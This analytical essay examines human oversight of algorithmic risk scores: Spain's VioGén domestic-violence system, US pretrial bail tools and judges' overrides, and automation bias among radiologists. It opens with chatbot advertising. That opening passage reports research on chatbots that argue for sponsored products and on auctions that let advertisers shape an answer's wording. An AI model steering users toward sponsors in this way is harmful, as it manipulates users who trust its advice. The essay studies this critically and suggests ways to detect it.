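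A specialised language model selects the ads shown in ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI has also tested ads that appear while ChatGPT prepares an answer, according to Schoon (2026) in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

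In October, Google also extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service, to ten more countries and promised to label them clearly. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that ads in the United States can now also appear after follow-up questions. In December, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The listing described using several messages in a chat to choose the ads.

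*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that the major documented services kept labelled ads visually separate from the answer, which is different from telling the chatbot to favour a sponsor in its own answers. An ad in a separate box can't disparage the alternatives, so its effect is probably closer to the chat placement result, where sponsorship changed little, than to the 61 per cent result. But the e-book experiment sponsored books at random, while commercial ads are matched to what the user has just said. The Netflix estimates suggest that such matching accounts for much of a recommendation's effect.

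OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which are closer to the persuasive chatbots. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* says that people who click on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. The test covers some American advertisers, and OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, according to a Korean news report, 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*. Users therefore know whose agent they are talking to. But labels had little effect in the e-book experiment once the chatbot could argue for the product, and no experiment described here has tested a chat in which everything is an advertisement.

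Researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the wording of a chatbot's answer. Companies would have a commercial reason to use these auctions, because people often fail to recognise ads in a chatbot's reply. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising.

Outsiders would struggle to prove such a change without the company's instructions and records. But they could ask a chatbot about the same products many times and compare how it describes them. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing in shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. The length of the descriptions may be another clue, since the subtle chatbot in the e-book experiment still wrote 29 more words about each sponsored book than about the others.

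## Spain's risk score for domestic violence

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. The resulting risk score largely determines how much protection the woman gets. An officer who follows a bad score harms someone else, unlike a shopper who picks the wrong fund on a chatbot's advice.

The interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, following a 2004 law on violence against women. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. By January 2025, police had used it to make more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), the protocol for the current version.

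### From the questionnaire to a risk level

After a report, an officer interviews the woman and tries to check her account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the man's version. The officer then fills in a form. The form introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, such as whether the man had used a weapon or threatened suicide, and whether the woman had recently told him she wanted to leave. VioGén adds up the indicators that are present, giving some more weight than others, and converts the total into a risk level.

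AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, declined to disclose the exact formula. But *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, lists the cut-offs for an earlier version. A total of up to about 9.4 points meant no appreciable risk, up to 21.9 low risk, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme.

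In that version, a mental disorder in the aggressor added 3 points. A woman with 20 points would be rated low risk, but medium if the officer learned that the man had a mental disorder, and that difference could determine whether police patrolled near her home.

VioGén's designers wanted the lowest risk category to miss few dangerous cases, but they also wanted the size of each category to match the protection police could provide. A "low" rating therefore partly means that other women need police protection more. However, the cut-offs do not move whenever a budget changes, and the share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from about 6 per cent in 2015 to 13 per cent in 2021. Eticas thus goes too far in concluding that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as police have the resources to handle.

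Since 2019, VioGén has also separately calculated the risk of homicide. A high result can automatically raise the woman's risk level and add a notice recommending that the court order an expert assessment.

### Protection measures and the officer's power to change the level

Each level brings mandatory police measures, on top of those for the levels below. The current protocol has four levels:

| Level | Main measures | Next review |
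|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency contacts, safety advice, calls or visits | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home, workplace and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for electronic tracking | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

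Officers can raise the risk level VioGén assigns but cannot lower it. Eticas described this rule in 2022, and the 2025 protocol keeps it. Officers may raise the level after seeing VioGén's result if they notice signs of danger that the form does not cover.

The restriction is a sensible precaution, since lowering a level by mistake could leave a woman unprotected, which is worse than wasting police time by raising one unnecessarily. But it means overrides can correct only scores that are too low.

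Officers can also influence protection in ways that an override rate wouldn't capture. They decide whether each indicator is present, and they can redo the form for up to 72 hours before sending the final version to the court, so an officer who disagrees with the level might reconsider the answers. Officers can also add protective measures without changing the level.

### How often officers keep the score

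Officers keep VioGén's score in about 95 per cent of cases. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch both take this figure from a 2014 study, so it describes an old version of the system. Spanish officials gave roughly the same figure in a 2024 New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted.

The investigation also examined reports from a Spanish judicial agency containing the risk scores of 98 women whose current or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. In total, 247 women were killed after a VioGén assessment between 2007 and the time of the investigation, but the ministry declined to release their scores. Some later accounts, including *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), wrongly give the figure as 55 of 247.

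Lobna Hemid was one of the women whose risk VioGén rated as low. In January 2022, her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home near Madrid. The police accepted the score, and a court released him the next day. Hemid obtained a restraining order a few days later, but relatives and friends said he largely ignored it. Seven weeks after the report, he killed Hemid, who was 32, and then himself.

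It is hard to know how much the formula contributed to this failure. A police report noted that Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours and staff at her children's school said the police had not interviewed them, although some had heard her screams or seen signs of trouble. An officer who had spoken to them might have entered different answers or found a reason to raise the risk level.

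Other women describe similar problems with the information used by VioGén. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, and over 80 per cent reported difficulties with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack while answering it. Another said officers refused to take her report, so she travelled to another city, where VioGén rated her risk as high. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network and does not treat them as representative. Still, their accounts show why checking a score can require checking the interview it is based on.

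The ministry objects to judging VioGén by the scores of women who were later killed. Some were killed more than a year after their first assessment, and others were killed by a different partner from the one police had assessed. These are fair reasons not to count all 55 cases as errors by the software, but they would be easier to weigh if the ministry published the scores and dates for all 247 women.

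### Why a score works as a default

The risk level VioGén assigns takes effect unless an officer raises it, so it works as a default. Sanz Gallardo attributes its influence to anchoring, heavy workloads and the measures already attached to each level.

Anchoring is plausible because officers see the level before deciding whether to change it. Sanz Gallardo also argues that the level affects how officers interpret the interview and its warning signs. This argument fits later reviews better than the first assessment, when the officer must finish the questions before a level appears.

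Workload gives officers another reason not to change the score, because finding a danger that the form missed may take another interview or a visit to the neighbours. The commander of the military police in Seville province told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that officers relied more on the automated scores when the pandemic added to their work.

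An officer who raises the risk level also creates work for colleagues. Raising it from low to medium commits the police to patrols, and if the officer cannot arrange all the measures, the officer must inform superiors and record the problem. Keeping the default level requires none of this, so the default is stronger than a nudge.

It is less clear how fear of blame affects officers' decisions. An officer who keeps a low score can point to it if the man attacks again, while one who raises it may have to justify taking patrols away from somebody else. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, whose experiments with Matute compared open and covert recommendations, thinks people credit the system when it succeeds and blame the human when it fails. If officers expect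 to be blamed in this way, they have a reason to raise more scores. Neither comment is a measurement of what officers fear.

The default can also influence people outside the police. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. A judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly and to protect her. Hemid's brother-in-law said that Hemid's lawyer had told him the police would do nothing because her score was low.

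All this makes it likely that the score influences decisions, but it does not reveal how often.

### How to read a 95 per cent acceptance rate

Eticas concludes from the 95 per cent acceptance rate that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. That may be true, but the rate alone is not enough to show it.

Suppose VioGén produces 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and officers override 50. They have accepted 95 per cent of the scores. The results depend on which ones they changed:

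| | Every override corrects an error | Overrides fall at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores corrected | 50 | 5 |
| Sound scores spoiled | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong final ratings | 50 | 140 |

In the first case, officers catch half of the errors. In the second, only a tenth of the scores they override are wrong, because only a tenth of all scores are wrong. They correct five errors and create 45 new ones, so the final ratings are worse than if they had overridden none.

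The acceptance rate limits how many errors officers can correct. With 50 overrides, they can fix at most 50 errors, so at least half of the 100 wrong scores go uncorrected.

VioGén doesn't let officers lower scores, so if some of the 100 wrong scores in the example are too high, officers can't correct them. Raising a correct score gives a woman more protection than necessary, which is usually much less harmful than giving her too little. Random increases could therefore protect some women even if they made the ratings less accurate, provided they didn't take officers away from women in greater danger.

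Wrong scores are also hard to identify. According to the interior ministry, about 14 per cent of women rated low risk reported further harm. If "low" means a risk of around 14 per cent, an attack on one of these women does not prove that VioGén misjudged her case. Researchers can check whether a risk level is accurate across many women, but they can rarely tell from one woman's outcome whether her level was right.

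Researchers could take women to whom VioGén gave the same risk level and compare those whose level an officer then raised with those whose level stayed the same. If officers recognise dangers that the form misses, the women they moved up should face more attacks. But these women also receive more protection, which should prevent some attacks. Equal rates of attack in the two groups could therefore mean that the officers chose at random, or that they chose well and the protection worked.

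Agudo proposes that people record their own decision before seeing the algorithm's. In VioGén, the officer could choose a risk level after the last question and before the score appears. This would not solve the problem that protection affects outcomes, but it would show how often officers initially disagree with VioGén and how often they then switch to its level.

### Evidence that VioGén helps

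VioGén's defenders can cite a reasonable record of prediction. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by López Ossorio's team found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman whose aggressor attacks again than to one whose aggressor doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. VioGén therefore does better than chance, though only modestly at the lower end of that range.

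The ministry's figures also show reports of further harm rising with the score, from 8 per cent of women at negligible risk to 14 per cent at low risk. These two levels accounted for 55 of the 98 killings, but they also covered 83 per cent of active cases in 2024. If that share had applied throughout, women at medium risk or above would have been killed at nearly four times the rate of the others. The comparison is rough because it combines different years, and extra protection may have prevented some killings at the higher levels. It suggests that the scores carry useful information even though they miss many of the worst cases.

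Homicide is especially hard to predict because it is rare. The ministry says about 0.03 per cent of the women who have reported violence since 2007 have been killed. Eticas cites the developers' finding that the homicide calculation flagged 84 per cent of the cases that ended in a killing and correctly left 60 per cent of the rest unflagged. If it performed equally well among 100,000 women, of whom 30 would later be killed, it would flag about 25 of the 30 along with about 40,000 others, which is more women than police could guard.

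The ministry also reports that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007. It is unclear how much of this fall VioGén caused, because Spain introduced other measures over the same period and there was no comparable group of women whom police assessed without VioGén. A growing number of less serious reports could also have lowered the percentage. The criminologist Juanjo Medina called VioGén "among the best things available" in 2020, and told the New York Times in 2024 that its effectiveness remained unclear. These views are compatible, because a tool can be better than the alternatives even if nobody knows how much violence it prevents.

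Most studies of VioGén come from people who developed it or work for the ministry or the police. Eticas never received the data it requested, which limits its own analysis. It reports that VioGén gave lower scores to murdered women who had no children, but it inferred this from protection orders. Of the women killed after reporting violence, 48 of the 100 with children had received an order, compared with 6 of the 21 without children. Courts grant these orders, so the difference does not show that the algorithm treated the two groups differently.

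A better score would also not help women who never contact the police. Eticas found that, in the regions that use VioGén, 73 per cent of the women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 had not previously reported their killer.

### VioGén 2

The government announced an overhaul in January 2025, and VioGén 2 came into force on 30 June. Officials described the overhaul as a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Police now have to enter more information about each woman, agencies can share data more easily, and VioGén can no longer rate anyone as facing no risk. According to the protocol, that rating was removed because some women who had received it later suffered serious attacks.

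The new "low" level is meant to describe the risk the average victim faces, whereas the old "no appreciable risk" level referred to the general population. The change in protection seems smaller than the change in wording. Under the old rules, women in the bottom category received the same help as anyone else reporting a crime, a review every three months and protection if necessary, according to the equality ministry (Ministerio de Igualdad). Women now rated low risk who have no court measures still get a review within 90 days, and their help is mostly advice, contact numbers and calls. But the wording could matter to a judge or lawyer who reads the score without knowing how VioGén produced it.

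The reform kept the main features of the default. Measures still follow automatically from the level, and officers still see the level before deciding whether to raise it. The protocol gives officers the final decision and states that VioGén does not use machine learning or adjust its own cut-offs.

The Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) lists 104,770 active cases four months after the change, with 85 per cent at low risk, 14 per cent at medium and just under 1 per cent at high or extreme. About 85 per cent of cases were also in the bottom two categories in November 2024, so removing the "no risk" label does not seem to have moved many women into the levels that bring patrols.

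*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms because only 1 per cent of active cases were rated at high or extreme risk. Extreme danger may be rare, so a small share is not by itself evidence of error. The share was also about 1 per cent in 2021 and 0.2 per cent in 2015. The region would have a stronger case if it showed that many women rated at lower levels were suffering serious attacks.

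Spain's coordinating prosecutor for violence against women called VioGén 2 a "good" tool the same month in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026). But the forensic units that assess victims were overloaded, and some did not yet exist. VioGén recommends an expert assessment when it detects a risk of lethal violence, so a shortage of experts weakens one of the few checks that do not depend on the police officer.

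So far, the number of killings is weak evidence of whether the reform has worked. Men killed 48 current or former partners in 2025, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* (2025). The total for 2026 had reached 47 by 25 November, and in 34 of those cases there was no previous report against the killer, according to AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026). That leaves 13 cases in which a report could have led to a VioGén score, too few to compare one version of the system with another. To judge the reform, researchers would need the rate of repeat attacks at each risk level and a record of which scores officers raised.

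The interior ministry is already preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from an analysis of dozens of murders and attempted murders. The next government will have to introduce it, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026).

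## American judges and pretrial risk scores

Spanish police keep VioGén's score in about 95 per cent of cases, but American judges depart from algorithmic bail recommendations much more often. In one large city, they rejected more than half of the recommendations to keep someone in jail. This is the best counter-example to the fear that overseers just approve the software's recommendations. Yet most judges in that city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which shows that overseers can be independent and still fail to correct errors.

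### How a risk score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return to court, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or set money bail. Defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail. The legal goal is to set the lightest terms that will bring defendants back to court and protect the public.

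A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Researchers call both outcomes pretrial misconduct. The score does not estimate whether the defendant is guilty.

Some of these tools are very simple. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the formula that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013. Court staff answered yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, and the answers gave a total of 0 to 24 points. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Staff then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points and decided within a few minutes.

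Somebody still has to choose how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's legislature did so in June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants on those terms. To match the judges' existing release rate, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. A judge who overrides such a recommendation may therefore accept the prediction and disagree only with the legislature's cutoff.

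### Kentucky's 2011 reform

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, where before they could ignore it. They could reject the recommendation if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

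Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by 4. Release without bail rose by 13 points. The overall increase was smaller probably because many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home anyway.

Old habits may not explain the whole decline. Kentucky stopped using its 2011 formula in mid-2013, and Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations.

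Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were also more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, said that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the tool, which Kentucky had introduced as a bail reform, increased racial disparities in release.

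This looks like selective adherence, because judges followed the same label for some people and not for others. But geography could have added to the disparity. If judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendation more often, the statewide gap would widen even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that the charge also matters. Some judges thought the tools gave too little weight to certain gun charges or a long juvenile record, and too much to old convictions or a low level of education. Some also relied on the score to save time, since hearings often last less than five minutes. Judges were well aware of how their decisions might reflect on them.

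### Adding a recommendation to the same risk level

Kentucky's judges often ignored the recommendation, but it still changed many of their decisions. Albright could separate its effect from that of the risk score because staff calculated the risk level the same way before and after June 2011, and judges could hear it in both periods. The law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

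Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31 per cent, rose by 15 percentage points (about half) relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

A stricter comparison includes only defendants near the line, since one with 13 points is much like one with 14. Even before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Their label, "moderate", sounded better than "high", and fewer of them had a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The additional 6.2 percentage points are Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

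That estimate may be slightly too large, because some judges did not ask for the risk level until the law required it. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. Crossing that line changed the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. With that correction, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent, for defendants near the line.

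The most persuasive check involves people charged with minor offences who scored zero. A judge could easily see that they were low risk, so the official label gave the judge no new information. Their chance of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The law was also about 150 pages long and required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out, but could not rule out every other change that might have affected low-risk defendants more than high-risk ones.

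Evidence from sentencing also suggests that recommendations and scores influence judges. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. Albright also cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which found that mistakes in calculating the sentences recommended by advisory guidelines affected the sentences judges imposed. Even judges who feel free to depart from a recommendation may therefore move towards a wrong one.

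### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge who follows it. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake, but if the judge was following a recommendation to release, part of the blame goes to whoever wrote it. Keeping a harmless person in jail rarely looks like a mistake, because nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

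In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

p × B > q × D.

Here p is the chance that the defendant will commit misconduct after release without money bail, and B is the blame the judge would then face. Similarly, q is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and D is the burden on the judge of jailing someone.

If p is 15 per cent, B is 10, q is 50 per cent and D is 2, the expected blame is 1.5 and the expected downside of detention is 1, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation halves the blame, the expected blame falls to 0.75 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the estimated risk has not changed.

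The Kentucky results fit this model but do not prove it. They are evidence against the idea that a recommendation matters only because it reveals the prediction. A recommendation could also work as a default, since judges must give a reason to override it, although saying "flight risk" on the phone takes little effort. Or judges might think they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. Either explanation would predict the same rise in lenient decisions.

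Elections test the blame explanation more directly, because they make a visible mistake riskier for judges without changing the paperwork. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a 2024 paper on bail, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This supports the explanation, though judges might also become tougher before an election even without an algorithm.

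Fear of blame can make judges more lenient when the recommendation is to release and harsher when it is to detain. Whoever writes the recommendations can use this to change how many people go to jail without improving the predictions, as Kentucky's legislature did.

### Whether overrides improve on the algorithm

As the worked example on VioGén showed, counting overrides cannot establish whether they correct errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated the quality of judges' overrides, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The software there recommended either release or detention.

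| Recommendation | Share of cases | Judges overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |

Judges took the software's recommendations into account, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But they still overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations overall.

To judge those disagreements fairly, Angelova and colleagues had to separate skill from leniency. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the software but ranks defendants in the same order would release the same people, so any difference in misconduct rates comes from the judge ranking defendants better or worse than the software does.

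Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. To estimate it, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with scores below a given level. The behavior of the people they released indicates how all defendants with such scores would have behaved, including those a stricter judge would have jailed.

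Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate is imprecise, with an interval of roughly 41 to 97 per cent.

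The paper's averages show how judges could do worse than if they had chosen at random which defendants to release. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if judges had released everybody. If both figures are right, only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct after release, which makes them safer on average than the people the judges released. This calculation is very sensitive to the 14.7 per cent estimate, and the true figure for the jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent.

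Judges may care more about preventing violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. By this measure, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results also held separately for defendants of different races and ages. However, the data record arrests, not crimes, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol.

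The conclusion also relies heavily on comparing judges with one another. Without that comparison, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from zero to 98 per cent. But when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87 per cent.

These judges had the independence that human oversight requires. They reached their own conclusions and acted on them, often against the software's advice. But to correct errors, they also needed to disagree in the cases where the software was wrong, and disagreeing more often does not make judges better at picking out those cases.

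### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in this group. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

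The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the software left out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from court staff that a defendant might be dangerous.

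Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Better judges were less prone to this. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to set money bail.

Judges' performance was fairly stable over time. If a judge's early cases pointed to a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was on average 0.69 points above it. A court could therefore learn about its judges' performance by tracking their overrides, although the estimates are generally too imprecise to grade each judge reliably.

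These results suggest that the power to override can be valuable or harmful, depending on the judge. But the study tested hurried oversight. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Judges with time to ask questions might find more of the information that made the better judges' overrides useful.

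### The randomised trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a risk score in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge deciding on initial release received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, and decided without them in the others. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors. More than 40 American counties use it.

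Random selection lets researchers count mistakes that nobody can observe directly. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would commit misconduct if released without cash bail. The judge releases 120 of those 200 without the score and 110 with it. The researchers can count both numbers because those people go on to commit misconduct. Since the groups are alike, the judge must have set cash bail for ten more of the risky defendants when the score was available. The same reasoning works for the 800 who would have behaved well, so the researchers can compare both kinds of mistake.

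*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model made the decisions less accurate.

The judge in Dane County therefore did better than the algorithm, whereas most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. The two places used different risk scores, and the Dane County judge may have resembled the tenth of the city's judges who did better than the algorithm. The comparisons also differ, because Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's and so tested only how well it ranked defendants. An algorithm that makes the decision also needs a cutoff between release and bail. If the cutoff is too strict, the algorithm will make many mistakes even if it ranks defendants well.

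The two studies agree on the narrower point that a person and an algorithm together may do no better than either alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's reform had a larger effect at first, but much of it faded.

### Laboratory evidence on scores and the order of judgement

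Experiments with members of the public can show how people use a risk score when every participant sees the same cases. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether defendants would commit pretrial misconduct. People who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They also poorly judged both their own accuracy and the score's, which makes it hard to know when to override the score.

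The score also tended to raise participants' estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. This resembles what happened in Kentucky, though the laboratory participants only made predictions and did not decide whether to release anyone.

Green criticised oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). In earlier work, Green and Chen also found that when participants had to make decisions and not just predictions, seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight against other considerations. A judge could therefore reject the software's recommendation and still give risk more weight because of the score.

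A wrong output can influence people even after they stop using the software. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. The table shows how often participants misclassified that type, in per cent:

| | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
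|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35 | 24 |
| AI, with a warning about errors | 32 | 15 |
| Never had the AI | 4 | 6 |

The warning made little difference while the AI was giving advice, but it seems to have reduced the number of mistakes people carried over afterwards. The unassisted group made few errors, so the task was easy, and people were following the AI on images they could have classified correctly on their own.

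Agudo proposes that people record their own decision before seeing the algorithm's, which might be a safeguard. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this idea. Participants judged defendants in several criminal cases, and a supposed AI system gave its verdict either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect verdicts affected participants' judgements and reduced accuracy most when participants saw them first.

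This supports the proposal, which courts could adopt cheaply. But the participants were not judges, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Deciding first may also make people cling to their answer when the software is right, replacing some automation bias with algorithm aversion.

Having judges decide before they see the score also gives them no new information about the defendant. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city were already reaching their own conclusions. Even if they had decided first, they could still have given too much weight to an out-of-state address or a violent arrest in somebody else's case.

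## Doctors and AI diagnoses

Many doctors, including some with long experience, follow wrong AI diagnoses that researchers have planted. Yet doctors ought to be better overseers than the hurried judges in the bail studies, since they train for years, owe each patient a duty of care, and often face questions whose answers researchers can check. Trials in working clinics are more encouraging, at least partly because the software there is usually right.

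### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, such as whether to take a tissue sample, but it is not a diagnosis.

Next to each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. In fact the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category, in per cent:

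| | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Thomas Dratsch had expected wrong AI suggestions to sway beginners, but was surprised that they also affected the very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

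The radiologists sometimes overrode good advice, choosing the wrong category for about a fifth of the images that came with a correct suggestion. If these rates are applied to the 40 test images, inexperienced radiologists got about 62 per cent right and very experienced ones about 71 per cent. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70 per cent. Like most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the inexperienced radiologists sometimes overrode the system they were checking and did worse than it overall.

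Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it was too high. In a clinic, this mistake could lead to extra tests for healthy women.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, points out that the system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than doctors would see from clinical software. If only 5 per cent of suggestions were wrong and readers behaved the same way, even the inexperienced group would get about 77 per cent right. However, readers might check the suggestions less, because a system that is nearly always right gives them less reason to.

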